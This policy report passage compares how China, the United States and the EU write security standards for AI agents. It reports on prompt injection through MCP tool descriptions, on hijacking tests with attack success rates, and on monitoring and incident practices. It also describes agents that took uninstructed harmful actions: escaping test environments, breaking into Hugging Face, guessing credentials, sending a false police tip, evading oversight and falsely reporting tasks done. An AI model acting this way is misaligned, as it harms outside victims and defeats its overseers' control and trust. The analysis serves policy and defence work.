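The CAC may not have to wait for the mandatory standard. *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (Zhao Jingwu, 2026), a December commentary in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, describes the national informatisation plan for the five years to 2030, which the Communist Party's cybersecurity commission had recently issued. The plan calls for a risk assessment system in important sectors and better procedures for assessing and filing agents, AI models that run on users' own devices, and services that imitate people.

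The CAC could use filing to give a non-binding TC260 document practical force, as it did with generative AI. If companies had to submit an assessment before launching an agent, the July practice guide could define what the assessment covers. The plan does not commit the CAC to this route, but it would be quicker than waiting for the mandatory standard.

Zhao, who teaches law at Beihang University in Beijing, thinks the harder problem is deciding who should carry the duties. Chinese law has tended to place most of them on developers and service providers, because they have the most control. With agents, he argues, it becomes difficult to prove who caused the harm, because a user may have granted careless permissions or a stranger may have planted malicious text in a page the agent read. He would extend security duties to deployers and users as well, in proportion to their actual control. He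 also wants logs and audits of agents' behaviour to solve the problem of proof.

The argument is sensible, but Zhao only partly addresses one of its risks. If four parties share a duty, each can shift responsibility to the other three unless the mandatory standard specifies what each must do.

#### A hint about the tests

In July four employees of China Mobile, one of the lead drafters, posted a draft on testing to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's technical rules. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 metrics in four groups. Its methods include static evaluation (normally inspecting a system without running it), dynamic evaluation (watching it run) and attack-defence evaluation (trying to break it).

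Attack-defence evaluation would improve on the national standard for generative AI, under which assessors check a provider's defences against injection attacks by reading documents and logs. An agent can be well documented and still obey instructions in a malicious email. But the metric also needs a pass mark, and in setting one the drafters will find out how strict a requirement the companies involved will accept. The IETF paper is also purely informational and does not commit China Mobile, let alone the CAC, to using the same tests in China.

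### What the companies have promised

Chinese industry groups have filled part of the gap with self-discipline pacts, which companies sign voluntarily, often with official encouragement. In July the Internet Society of China released one on how agents handle personal information. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other companies were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

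A broader pact followed in November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, the government's annual showcase for its internet policy. Twenty organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and Douyin, launched eight measures on subjects from trust and interoperability to users' rights. Under the security measure, according to Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), the signatories undertake to improve their systems for assessing risk in advance, monitoring agents, controlling behaviour and cutting an agent off when something abnormal happens. They will "strive to ensure" that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. They will also share information about risks and deal with them jointly, to prevent unauthorised actions, privacy leaks and even loss of control over an agent's behaviour.

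This measure passes the first of the five tests because it names its hazards, including loss of control, which most standards writers avoid. It does worse on the rest and gives an outsider nothing to measure. The promise to "improve" has no end point, so a company can keep it by upgrading its monitoring software once. The cut-off is a good idea and could have been a real requirement if the signatories had agreed on what counts as abnormal, how fast the agent must stop and whether it can finish the step it is on.

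The measure also seems to contain little that is new, at least for the biggest signatories. In the same article, Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun says the company already limits agents' permissions, automatically blocks high-risk operations, records every tool call, and can halt an agent partway through. These controls are more specific than anything in the pact's security measure. The pact seems unlikely to change how Tencent builds agents, though it might help smaller companies, which could copy the list.

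### The agent that nobody instructed

Together, the Chinese documents cover access and identity best. The advice to use a separate device, the July guide, the access controls in the interaction draft and the "permissions" in the mandatory standard all deal with what an agent can access. Most of a national series deals with identity.

The standards address hijacking less directly. Limits on access help, because a hijacked agent with few permissions can do little damage, and the proposed MCP standard may deal with attacks that arrive through tools. A guide co-written by Xinhuanet, the Xinhua news agency's website, explicitly calls for defences against prompt injection. Nobody has yet published a maximum acceptable success rate for such attacks, which would turn the call for defences into a requirement.

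China's standards are weakest on agents that cause harm without being told to. Chinese officials and engineers know about the problem. Zhao Zhiguo said in July that the risk had widened from technical failure to "loss of control" over decisions, in which an agent departs from what people expect, with unpredictable consequences. The China Software Industry Association has published a standard whose title suggests it might address the problem, *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), or "Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent". As an association standard, it is voluntary, so companies outside the association have little reason to consult it.

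There is no way yet to measure the problem. A tester can confirm in an afternoon that an agent has no access to the payroll database, but checking that it won't do something unwelcome with the access it does have means testing it in many situations, including ones where it gets stuck, and deciding what the user would have accepted in each. The safest approach at present is to have a person approve the actions that matter, as the Xinhuanet guide requires for anything that moves money. That would not have caught the false police tip, because submitting a form on a public website does not look high-risk until someone reads what is on the form.

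Better records would at least help people find out what happened. CESI says that its next standards for agents will cover auditing and transactions. In November, Wu Hequan, a senior Chinese engineer who has advised on internet policy for decades, similarly proposed checks before an agent runs, an audit of its behaviour while it works, and evidence for investigators afterwards. He said agents need this more than ordinary apps do because they learn, change and call on other agents. A certification test may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent behaves six months later.

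### Taking the standards abroad

Chinese drafters also want other countries to use their work. The agent standard is the only one of SAC's 29 projects with an official English translation planned from the start, which its drafters will also produce. In the English title, SAC translated *anquan* as "security" rather than "safety".

On 17 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the CAC and other organisations proposed a non-binding *Global Cooperation Initiative* on trust and interconnection between agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) says the initiative covers common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures.

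The more established route is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its members are governments, and companies can join its technical work. *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* lists the ITU's standardisation arm first among the bodies where China Mobile did the research it later brought to the mandatory standard. Work has therefore moved in both directions between China and international bodies, as the state-owned operator developed its ideas in an international forum and then led the drafting at home.

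The ITU suits Chinese operators because they have taken part in its committees for decades. Its recommendations are also widely used, though voluntary, since governments that lack the staff to write their own standards tend to adopt them. Companies can help approve most technical recommendations, but only governments decide on those with consequences for policy or regulation, which could easily include security requirements for agents. At the IETF, by contrast, anyone can post a draft, as the China Mobile team did, but it advances only if engineers from other companies, many of them American, find it useful enough to work on.

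## How does the United States write standards for AI agents?

In the United States, private organisations write most standards. Federal agencies send staff to their committees, pay for some of the research and buy products that meet the standards, but no agency has SAC's power to decide which national standards the country needs and who will draft them. These committees have done only a small part of the work on AI agents so far. Most of it has come from the companies that build agents and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory in the Commerce Department that has no power to regulate AI companies.

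### The committees and their rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, writes no standards itself. It accredits more than 200 organisations that do, including UL and the fire protection association behind the National Electrical Code. ANSI approves a developer's document as an American National Standard if the developer has followed ANSI's procedural rules, which work roughly like this:

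1. The developer announces the project, and anyone whom the standard would directly affect may take part, without having to join the organisation.
2. It sorts the voting members into interest groups, such as producers, users and general interest. On a safety standard, no group should hold more than a third of the seats.
3. It publishes the draft for comment, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. It answers each objection in writing. If the objector is still unhappy, the voting members see the objection and can change their votes.
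5. The members vote, and the usual threshold for approval is two thirds.
6. Anyone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal to the developer and then to ANSI.

ANSI hears appeals about procedure and does not judge a standard's technical content. If a balanced committee fairly agrees on the requirement that "agents shall be appropriately secured", ANSI has no reason to reject it.

The balance rule also works only if people from each affected group join the committee. A committee on ladders can find a builders' union and a hospital doctor. A badly behaved agent could harm almost anyone who runs a website, but few of these people have an employer who would pay them to sit on a committee about agents, and the Philadelphia police probably would not have thought to send a delegate.

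Federal law gives these committees much of their influence. Agencies, above all the Defense Department, used to write thousands of their own specifications. In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA), Congress told them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable one exists must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's Circular A-119 defines a voluntary consensus body by its openness, balance, due process, appeals process and consensus. Organisations can qualify without ANSI accreditation.

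The act favors using standards, but it doesn't require anyone to write one. If no committee has produced a standard for AI agents, an agency that needs one can write its own.

### What NIST does

NIST researchers develop tests, reference data and guidelines, and they bring companies together to discuss them. Civilian agencies must follow some of NIST's security guidelines for federal computer systems, because a 2014 law requires these agencies to follow NIST's mandatory standards, which refer to those guidelines. Everyone else can choose whether to follow the guidelines, and many companies do.

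The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute at NIST, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became CAISSI after 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. Federal documents since then use "SI agents" to mean ordinary AI agents, and the term does not imply that the systems are more intelligent than people.

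An early experiment by the centre shows how a measuring laboratory can find weaknesses that existing tests miss. NIST's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking, from January 2025, describes tests on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing public test set succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that testers wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Average success on a group of tasks also rose from 57% to 80% when the attacker had 25 tries instead of one.

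To be useful, a standard that sets a maximum attack success rate would have to specify who writes the attacks, how recently they were written, and how many attempts the attacker gets. If a committee had set the limit at 15% using the public attacks, this agent would have passed, but a patient attacker could still have hijacked it most of the time.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026 the centre launched a programme on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives it three pillars. The first is to help industry develop standards and to keep the United States in the lead in international standards bodies. The second is to support community-maintained open-source protocols, and the third is to research the security and identity of agents. The National Science Foundation is a partner and invests in the open-source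 work.

NIST said it worried that people would not adopt agents they couldn't trust, or that couldn't connect to anything. In its announcement, it also wrote of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". On the programme's own page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform the standards that industry will write. NIST therefore planned to supply material to committees, not to set its own requirements.

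#### What people asked for

The programme took in a consultation that was already running. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, asked how to measure and improve the security of agents and gave people 60 days to reply. According to CIO Dive, the centre wanted concrete examples and case studies, and warned that insecure agents could affect public safety. ANSI (2026) passed the request on to its members and described hijacking and backdoor attacks as typical threats. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model during training.

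The replies to NIST's request for information came from groups with different concerns. Anthropic (2026) called the questions urgent. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, included systems of many agents among the risks the institute studies. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two industry coalitions, one on cybersecurity and one on digital identity, described how companies were already using agents for security work.

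In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group in Washington, asked for a standard framework for deciding who gets access to AI models' most advanced hacking abilities, so that people defending networks could have tools that anonymous users could not. It also asked for a technical design for overseeing agents while they run, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents. Oversight and incident reporting were much more prominent in NIST's work by the autumn.

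The centre's staff published an overview of the replies on 18 May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It is a finished document, but it records opinions and sets no guidelines.

#### Identity, again

Like China's drafters, NIST began work on identity early. Its concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, open for comment until 2 April, proposed a practical project to test how far existing identity standards can serve agents. One such standard is OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. Authorisation, meaning what an agent may do on someone's behalf, is harder than identity because an agent needs narrower permissions than its user has. It might be allowed to read a calendar but not delete anything, and it may need to pass an even narrower permission to a second agent.

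On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second blog post in a series on agent identity. Blog posts let NIST's staff share their thinking quickly, but they are far less formal than a guideline, let alone a standard. China already had a numbered series of national documents on agent identity by then, although those are voluntary too.

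#### Controls that agencies would have to use

NIST's planned security overlays for AI may have the most force of its projects, because they draw on a catalogue of controls that federal agencies must already use to protect their systems. The catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than a thousand security controls, and many of the agencies' suppliers must also use it under their contracts. An overlay selects and tailors controls from the catalogue for one kind of system and explains how to apply each one. In 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* set out a plan for AI overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

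AU-9, an existing control in the catalogue, requires an organisation to protect its logs from unauthorised changes. In an ordinary office, that means keeping staff and intruders away from them. An overlay for agents could add that the agent must not be able to alter its own log. The Hugging Face break-in exposed this gap. An auditor could check the requirement in an afternoon, and a supplier that failed could lose a federal contract.

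The two agent overlays do not exist yet. When NIST updated its project page after the renaming order, it still listed both as proposed use cases. The only outline on the page was for predictive AI, which produces forecasts and scores.

#### Final documents and drafts

| Date (2026) | NIST document | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| February | Concept paper on agent identity | Proposal, comments closed 2 April |
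| 18 May | Summary of replies on agent security | Final, contains no guidelines |
| No date set | SP 800-53 overlays for agents | Planned |
| 16 October | Key practices on agent incidents, with NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, voluntary |
| 27 October | Blog post on agent identity design | Informal |
| 2 November | Report on a workshop about AI incidents | Final, contains no guidelines |
| 9 November | Taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a focus on agents | First public draft, comments until 18 December |

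The November taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage in a system's life at which they occur. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on attacks against agents and defences against them, and has a separate index for both. The taxonomy sets no requirements, but NIST wants other standards to use its vocabulary. That would help, since WG9 in China spent part of its spring meeting arguing about what an agent is.

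NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) has similar limits. It covers a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Participants discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", and asked how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. NIST's list of future work includes revising its general guide to computer security incidents.

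### Ten practices for agent incidents

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) in mid-October, three months after the break-in. NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks, and CISA helps to defend civilian ones. Johnson (2026), covering the release in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed over the summer that models had escaped from test environments and reached real organisations.

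The three agencies wrote the practices themselves. No balanced committee voted on them, and no company could delay them with an appeal. Some cryptographers are still nervous when they see NSA's name on a NIST document, because NIST once adopted Dual EC, a random number generator that many suspected NSA could predict. These practices are short and in plain English, so there is less room to hide anything in them.

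#### What counts as an incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The policies can be explicit or implicit, and the incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

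This definition separates agents that someone hijacks from agents that misbehave without an attacker. If an agent follows malicious text on a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed by the attacker and the case as ordinary cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies as a control incident because nobody told the agents to attack. Standards writers in China have hardly dealt with this kind of failure, and the American agencies have given it a name and a definition that other drafters can use.

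The less dramatic cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's automated test told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on web pages and carry them out, and did not forbid it to submit forms, so it is unclear whether the operator directed the false tip that the model sent to the police. The agencies' examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders, and lying to detectives surely breaks an implicit policy. But a company could still argue that one message in a spam folder was not "significant", and the company makes that decision first.

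The agencies also describe control incidents slightly differently. In announcing the document, NSA (2026) says they involve actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under that wording, an agent disabling a monitor inside its own test environment might not count, although it would under the joint definition. This difference could affect which incidents a company reports.

#### What the agencies ask for

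The ten practices follow the course of an incident. Companies should prepare technical controls and trained staff, watch for unexpected activity, and check that their monitors work. When something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence, shut the activity down, and strengthen containment before letting the agents run again. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

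Several of the controls read like a reply to the summer's events. The agencies tell companies to:

- restrict communication between agents to the intended channels, and look for hidden ways in which agents could leave things behind for later
- allow network access only to listed destinations where possible, and route it through a monitored gateway
- give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and its limits
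- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and security holes

The last item changes how engineers have to think. Anthropic's four earlier cases began with a test environment that was mistakenly open to the internet. A team that expects its agents to find such mistakes will want a second barrier.

Outside experts told Johnson that AI companies' test environments had lacked strong technical controls and outside monitoring that summer, so the practices go beyond what the industry was doing. The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents, but Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. Companies that followed the advice would have to pay for more human oversight or more conventional security,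 and would probably run fewer tests at once. The agencies also want executives to decide personally whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.

The agencies certainly finished faster than a committee could have. Their text may be more demanding than a committee's partly because no company gets a vote and partly because nobody has to follow it. Companies that would have fought a mandatory limit on their own AI monitors had little reason to fight a voluntary one.

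The wording also leaves companies a lot of discretion. A laboratory could almost test the network rule by checking whether an agent can reach a site that isn't on the list, but the words "where possible" let the company decide when the rule applies. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company could rate an incident as serious when another would not.

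#### The victims

In a December opinion article on the technology site TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some force, because the document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. In these incidents, Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police did not train, test or deploy the agents. They needed to know what had happened, which data the agents had accessed and whom to call.

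The agencies ask companies to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents, and one of the ten practices covers coordination with affected parties. These measures might have shortened the two months before the Philadelphia police heard from Anthropic, but victims can't make companies adopt them. An organisation that doesn't know an AI agent was responsible for an incident also won't know which company's channel to use. This is one practical argument for the identity codes that NIST and the Chinese committees are working on.

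### The protocols that companies wrote

Companies, meanwhile, have been writing the interoperability protocols that agents actually follow, and the authors of the two best known treated security rather differently.

Anthropic published the **Model Context Protocol (MCP)** in November 2024. It lets an agent connect to servers that offer tools, such as searching a database or sending a payment. Each server describes its tools in ordinary text, which the model reads. The first version gave servers on the internet no standard way to check who was connecting. The maintainers added one in March 2025, based on OAuth, and revised it in June, but they left it optional. In July 2025, researchers at Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet. They checked 119 by hand, and every one listed its tools without asking for credentials.

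A second weakness, which logging in does not fix, is that a malicious server can hide instructions in the tool descriptions the model reads. This is prompt injection through the protocol itself. The specification advises developers to distrust descriptions from servers they don't trust and says a person should be able to refuse a tool call. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. Protection therefore depends on the agent's developer, who can skip it and still have a product that works with MCP.

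Google released the **Agent2Agent (A2A)** protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, two months later. A2A has included authentication from the start. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how other agents must prove their identity, using the same methods as ordinary web services. Optional signatures, which show that nobody has tampered with a card, came a few months later. But A2A does not expose the other agent's internal workings, so, like China's identity scheme, it cannot detect a hijacked agent.

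In December 2025, MCP also moved to the Linux Foundation, under a new body that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Neither protocol has had to meet anything like ANSI's balance rule. Anyone can propose a change, and maintainers, many of them employees of companies that use the protocols, decide on it in public. This works well for fixing bugs, which contributors find quickly. But few contributors would have a reason to support a change that benefited people who don't use agents and made every agent slower or more annoying to use.

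The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) requires every finished specification to include a section on security, so authors at least have to discuss how someone might attack their design. Unfinished drafts are easy to find and overrate, and each one expires after six months unless its authors renew it. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on letting automated visitors identify themselves to websites by signing their requests.

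Some of the drafts cover more than identity. The benchmark for agent security by Han and colleagues at China Mobile includes a test for "excessive agency", which checks whether an agent deletes files, moves money or changes a system without explicit permission. The score is the share of test cases that the agent passes, and an agent that doesn't answer in time fails. In a test for collusion, the tester plants a message in memory that several agents share and checks whether they act on it together.

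These tests come closer than MCP or A2A to the failures of 2026, but they would have missed the most important parts of both cases. In July the agents started the message board themselves, so nobody had planted the messages. Han and colleagues allow only controlled, repeatable inputs and exclude unpredictable data from outside networks. That is sensible for repeatable laboratory tests, but it rules out the open web, where Claude Haiku 4.5 came across the police form.

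### What could make any of this bind

Nobody has to follow the October practices or the protocols by law. The most prominent attempt to get companies to commit themselves was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should have for their most advanced models:

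1. internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including measures to stop them hacking into systems
2. an internal team that checks the controls
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal requirements, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation made official. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

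The structure resembles financial auditing, which works partly because auditors can check the books against detailed accounting standards. AI auditors have no equivalent yet. The October practices are the obvious candidate, and although they are voluntary, they would gain some practical weight if the six companies told their auditors to use them. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A group made up of five AI developers and a company that sells them chips could not meet ANSI's balance rule, and federal agencies would have trouble treating it as a voluntary consensus body under Circular A-119.

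A California law provides a stronger means of enforcement. Since January 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, explain how the framework takes account of national and international standards, and follow it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A company that includes the October practices in its framework must follow them, but it can leave them out.

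Courts might use the practices too. A lawyer for a hacked organisation could produce the document and ask why the AI company had ignored advice from three federal agencies. After the *T.J. Hooper* case, the company might not be able to defend itself by saying that its competitors also relied on AI monitors.

Congress could go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced AI models, give the government power to block dangerous ones, and leave stricter state laws in place. The proposals differ considerably in other respects.

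- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties.

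The liability clause would help victims most. Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI had broken a particular standard, and insurers might start asking to see controls like those in the October practices, since they would be paying such claims. To apply the MONITOR Act's approval rule, the new regulator would need a written standard to judge models against. Under the NTTAA, it would have to prefer a suitable consensus standard if one existed, so AI companies would have a much better reason than they do now to spend years on a committee. If they waited, the regulator would probably start from what NIST had already written.

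Neither MONITOR's approval rule nor SAFE AI's evaluators would have prevented all of the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents were in a private test, so there was no release yet for a regulator to approve or refuse. Evaluators working inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

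## Do European standards under the AI Act cover AI agents?

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law of the kind that Congress is still debating, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It leaves most of the technical detail to standards, which private committees originally had until April 2025 to finish. By early December 2026, only one of the main standards appeared to have legal effect. None of the drafts treats AI agents as a separate category, but several would apply to some agents, and the cybersecurity draft could change how companies build them.

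### The law comes first

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have regulated many products, from toys to lifts, by writing "essential requirements" that state what a product must achieve. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks the European standards bodies to work out how companies can achieve it. If the Commission accepts the resulting standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities must presume that a product following it meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission estimates that standards bodies have written more than 3,600 harmonised standards in 30 years, according to johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political*.

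For the AI Act, the method works like this:

1. The Act sets a requirement. Under Article 15, for example, high-risk AI systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The Commission requests standards. It did this in May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed the Act, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.
3. CEN and CENELEC write them through a joint committee, JTC 21, which draws on more than 1,000 experts.
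4. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, collect public comments and vote.
5. The Commission checks whether the text reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and publishes the reference if it does.
6. A company follows the standard and gets the presumption, or proves in some other way that it complies.

The Act's "appropriate" is as vague as the word in "agents shall be appropriately secured". The other steps exist to give it a meaning.

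The European Commission orders standards for a particular law, so their legal effect is known in advance. It has no vote in JTC 21, the committee that drafts them. It can criticise a draft and refuse to publish the standard's reference, but it can't rewrite the text. In China the CAC can also order a standard, but its deputy director chairs the committee, and the finished text can bind companies directly. An American committee decides for itself whether to write a standard, which a regulator or court may later use.

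A company that breaks the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But for most high-risk uses, the company assesses its own system before selling it, and an outsider checks it only if an authority decides to investigate.

### Which agents the Act covers

The Act does not define an agent, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith et al., 2026) shows that agents fit the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The paper also shows that the requirements for an agent depend on what it is used for. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk and must meet all the essential requirements, while one built the same way to summarise meetings mainly has to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.

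This is awkward for companies that sell general-purpose agents, because they don't know how customers will use them. Nannini and colleagues say such a company can forbid uses like recruitment and credit scoring in its contracts and block them technically, or it can design for the strictest rules it can foresee.

The break-ins of 2026 mostly fall outside the high-risk rules, since they happened during companies' own tests. In September, Google also disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. JTC 21's standards concern finished systems, so they would not have helped in these cases. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice helps companies comply with them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU says its rules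 already give regulators the tools they need, while legal experts question how far those powers reach.

### What the drafts would ask of an agent

Nannini and colleagues used JTC 21's January 2026 drafts but could not quote most of them because they were confidential. They started from the Act's articles and considered what any standard implementing them would have to contain. Their account is therefore a well-informed prediction, and the final standards may require less.

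**Cybersecurity (prEN 18282).** Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction to the model, such as "do not delete files", is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The software around the model has to make the action impossible. For example, an assistant that summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but has no function for sending or deleting them. An agent should also never have more access than the person it works for, and the provider should restrict its ability to run arbitrary code.

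Of all the European requirements, this one does best on the five tests. An auditor could plant a malicious email and see whether the assistant manages to send anything. The requirement would also change current practice, since many developers still rely on instructions. But it deals with attacks. *Artificial intelligence*, StandICT.eu's summary of the draft's scope, lists poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. An agent that does harm with permissions it legitimately holds, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the Philadelphia police site, could pass.

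**Human oversight and logging (prEN 18229-1).** Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor and interrupt a high-risk system. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent may learn to avoid oversight from examples in its training text or because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) rewarded it for doing so. They conclude that oversight has to work from outside the model. A person may need to approve each action that can't be undone, such as paying a supplier or emailing a stranger, before the agent takes it.

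The Act weakens this by requiring only that oversight measures be "appropriate and proportionate". Whether anyone has to approve a payment therefore depends largely on the provider's own risk assessment. Nannini and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Fink, who fears that the human overseer will become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and a supporting standard on logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to provide the details. The Hugging Face break-in showed that the agent must not be able to falsify this record. In one red-teaming study that Nannini and colleagues describe, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not.

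**Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2).** This draft covers performance measures, testing and resistance to hostile inputs. The committee can standardise only test methods that already exist, and researchers have few validated ones for agents, especially for groups of agents. The same agent can take different steps each time it runs, and its tools may return different results, so two laboratories testing it can easily disagree.

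Under the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, the provider would have to identify hazards, estimate the risks, control them and check that the controls work, taking the agent's autonomy into account. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so each company sets its own.

There is a reasonable case for leaving numerical limits out of the standard, because it has to cover both software that marks exams and software that helps run a power grid, and one number would make no sense for both. The kettle's limit of 0.75 milliamps works because it applies to one hazard in one kind of product. But without a set limit, a company can write a lenient criterion, meet it and claim the presumption of conformity. An auditor could criticise the criterion but would find no figure in the standard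 to compare it with.

**Quality management (EN 18286).** EN 18286 is the standard that JTC 21 has finished. It sets out how a company should organise its compliance work, including choosing a method for each legal requirement, keeping documents and monitoring the system after sale. By itself it changes rather little for agents, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that it "changes everything". A company could keep excellent records of an agent that has far too many permissions. The monitoring duty is the most useful part, because agents often cause problems that did not appear in testing.

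Together, the drafts probably go beyond current practice. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products cited by Nannini and colleagues, found that fewer than 10% of developers reported external safety evaluations.

### What happens after the sale

The EU's product rules suit a manufacturer that designs a whole product, tests it and ships it. Few agents come into being that way.

Most companies build an agent on a model that somebody else trained. The model's developer and the agent's provider have duties under different parts of the Act. The provider has to obtain the model's documentation and take the model's known limitations into account. Lawmakers amended some of these rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Suppliers of models, tools and services must now agree in writing what information and technical access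 they will give the provider of a high-risk system.

The exceptions matter for agents. Anyone who offers a tool to the public under an open-source licence is exempt, and many of the MCP servers that agents connect to are open source. Another exception covers companies whose terms forbid customers from turning their product into a high-risk system. If a customer breaks those terms by using a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, the customer legally becomes the provider, and the original company does not have to hand over any documentation. The customer may then have the provider's legal duties while knowing the least about how the agent works.

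Customers can also add tools. Suppose a company sells a recruitment agent that can read CVs and book interviews, and a customer connects it to a service that searches applicants' social media. The Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. Whoever makes such a change takes over the provider's duties, so this customer may well have taken them on by ticking a box in the settings.

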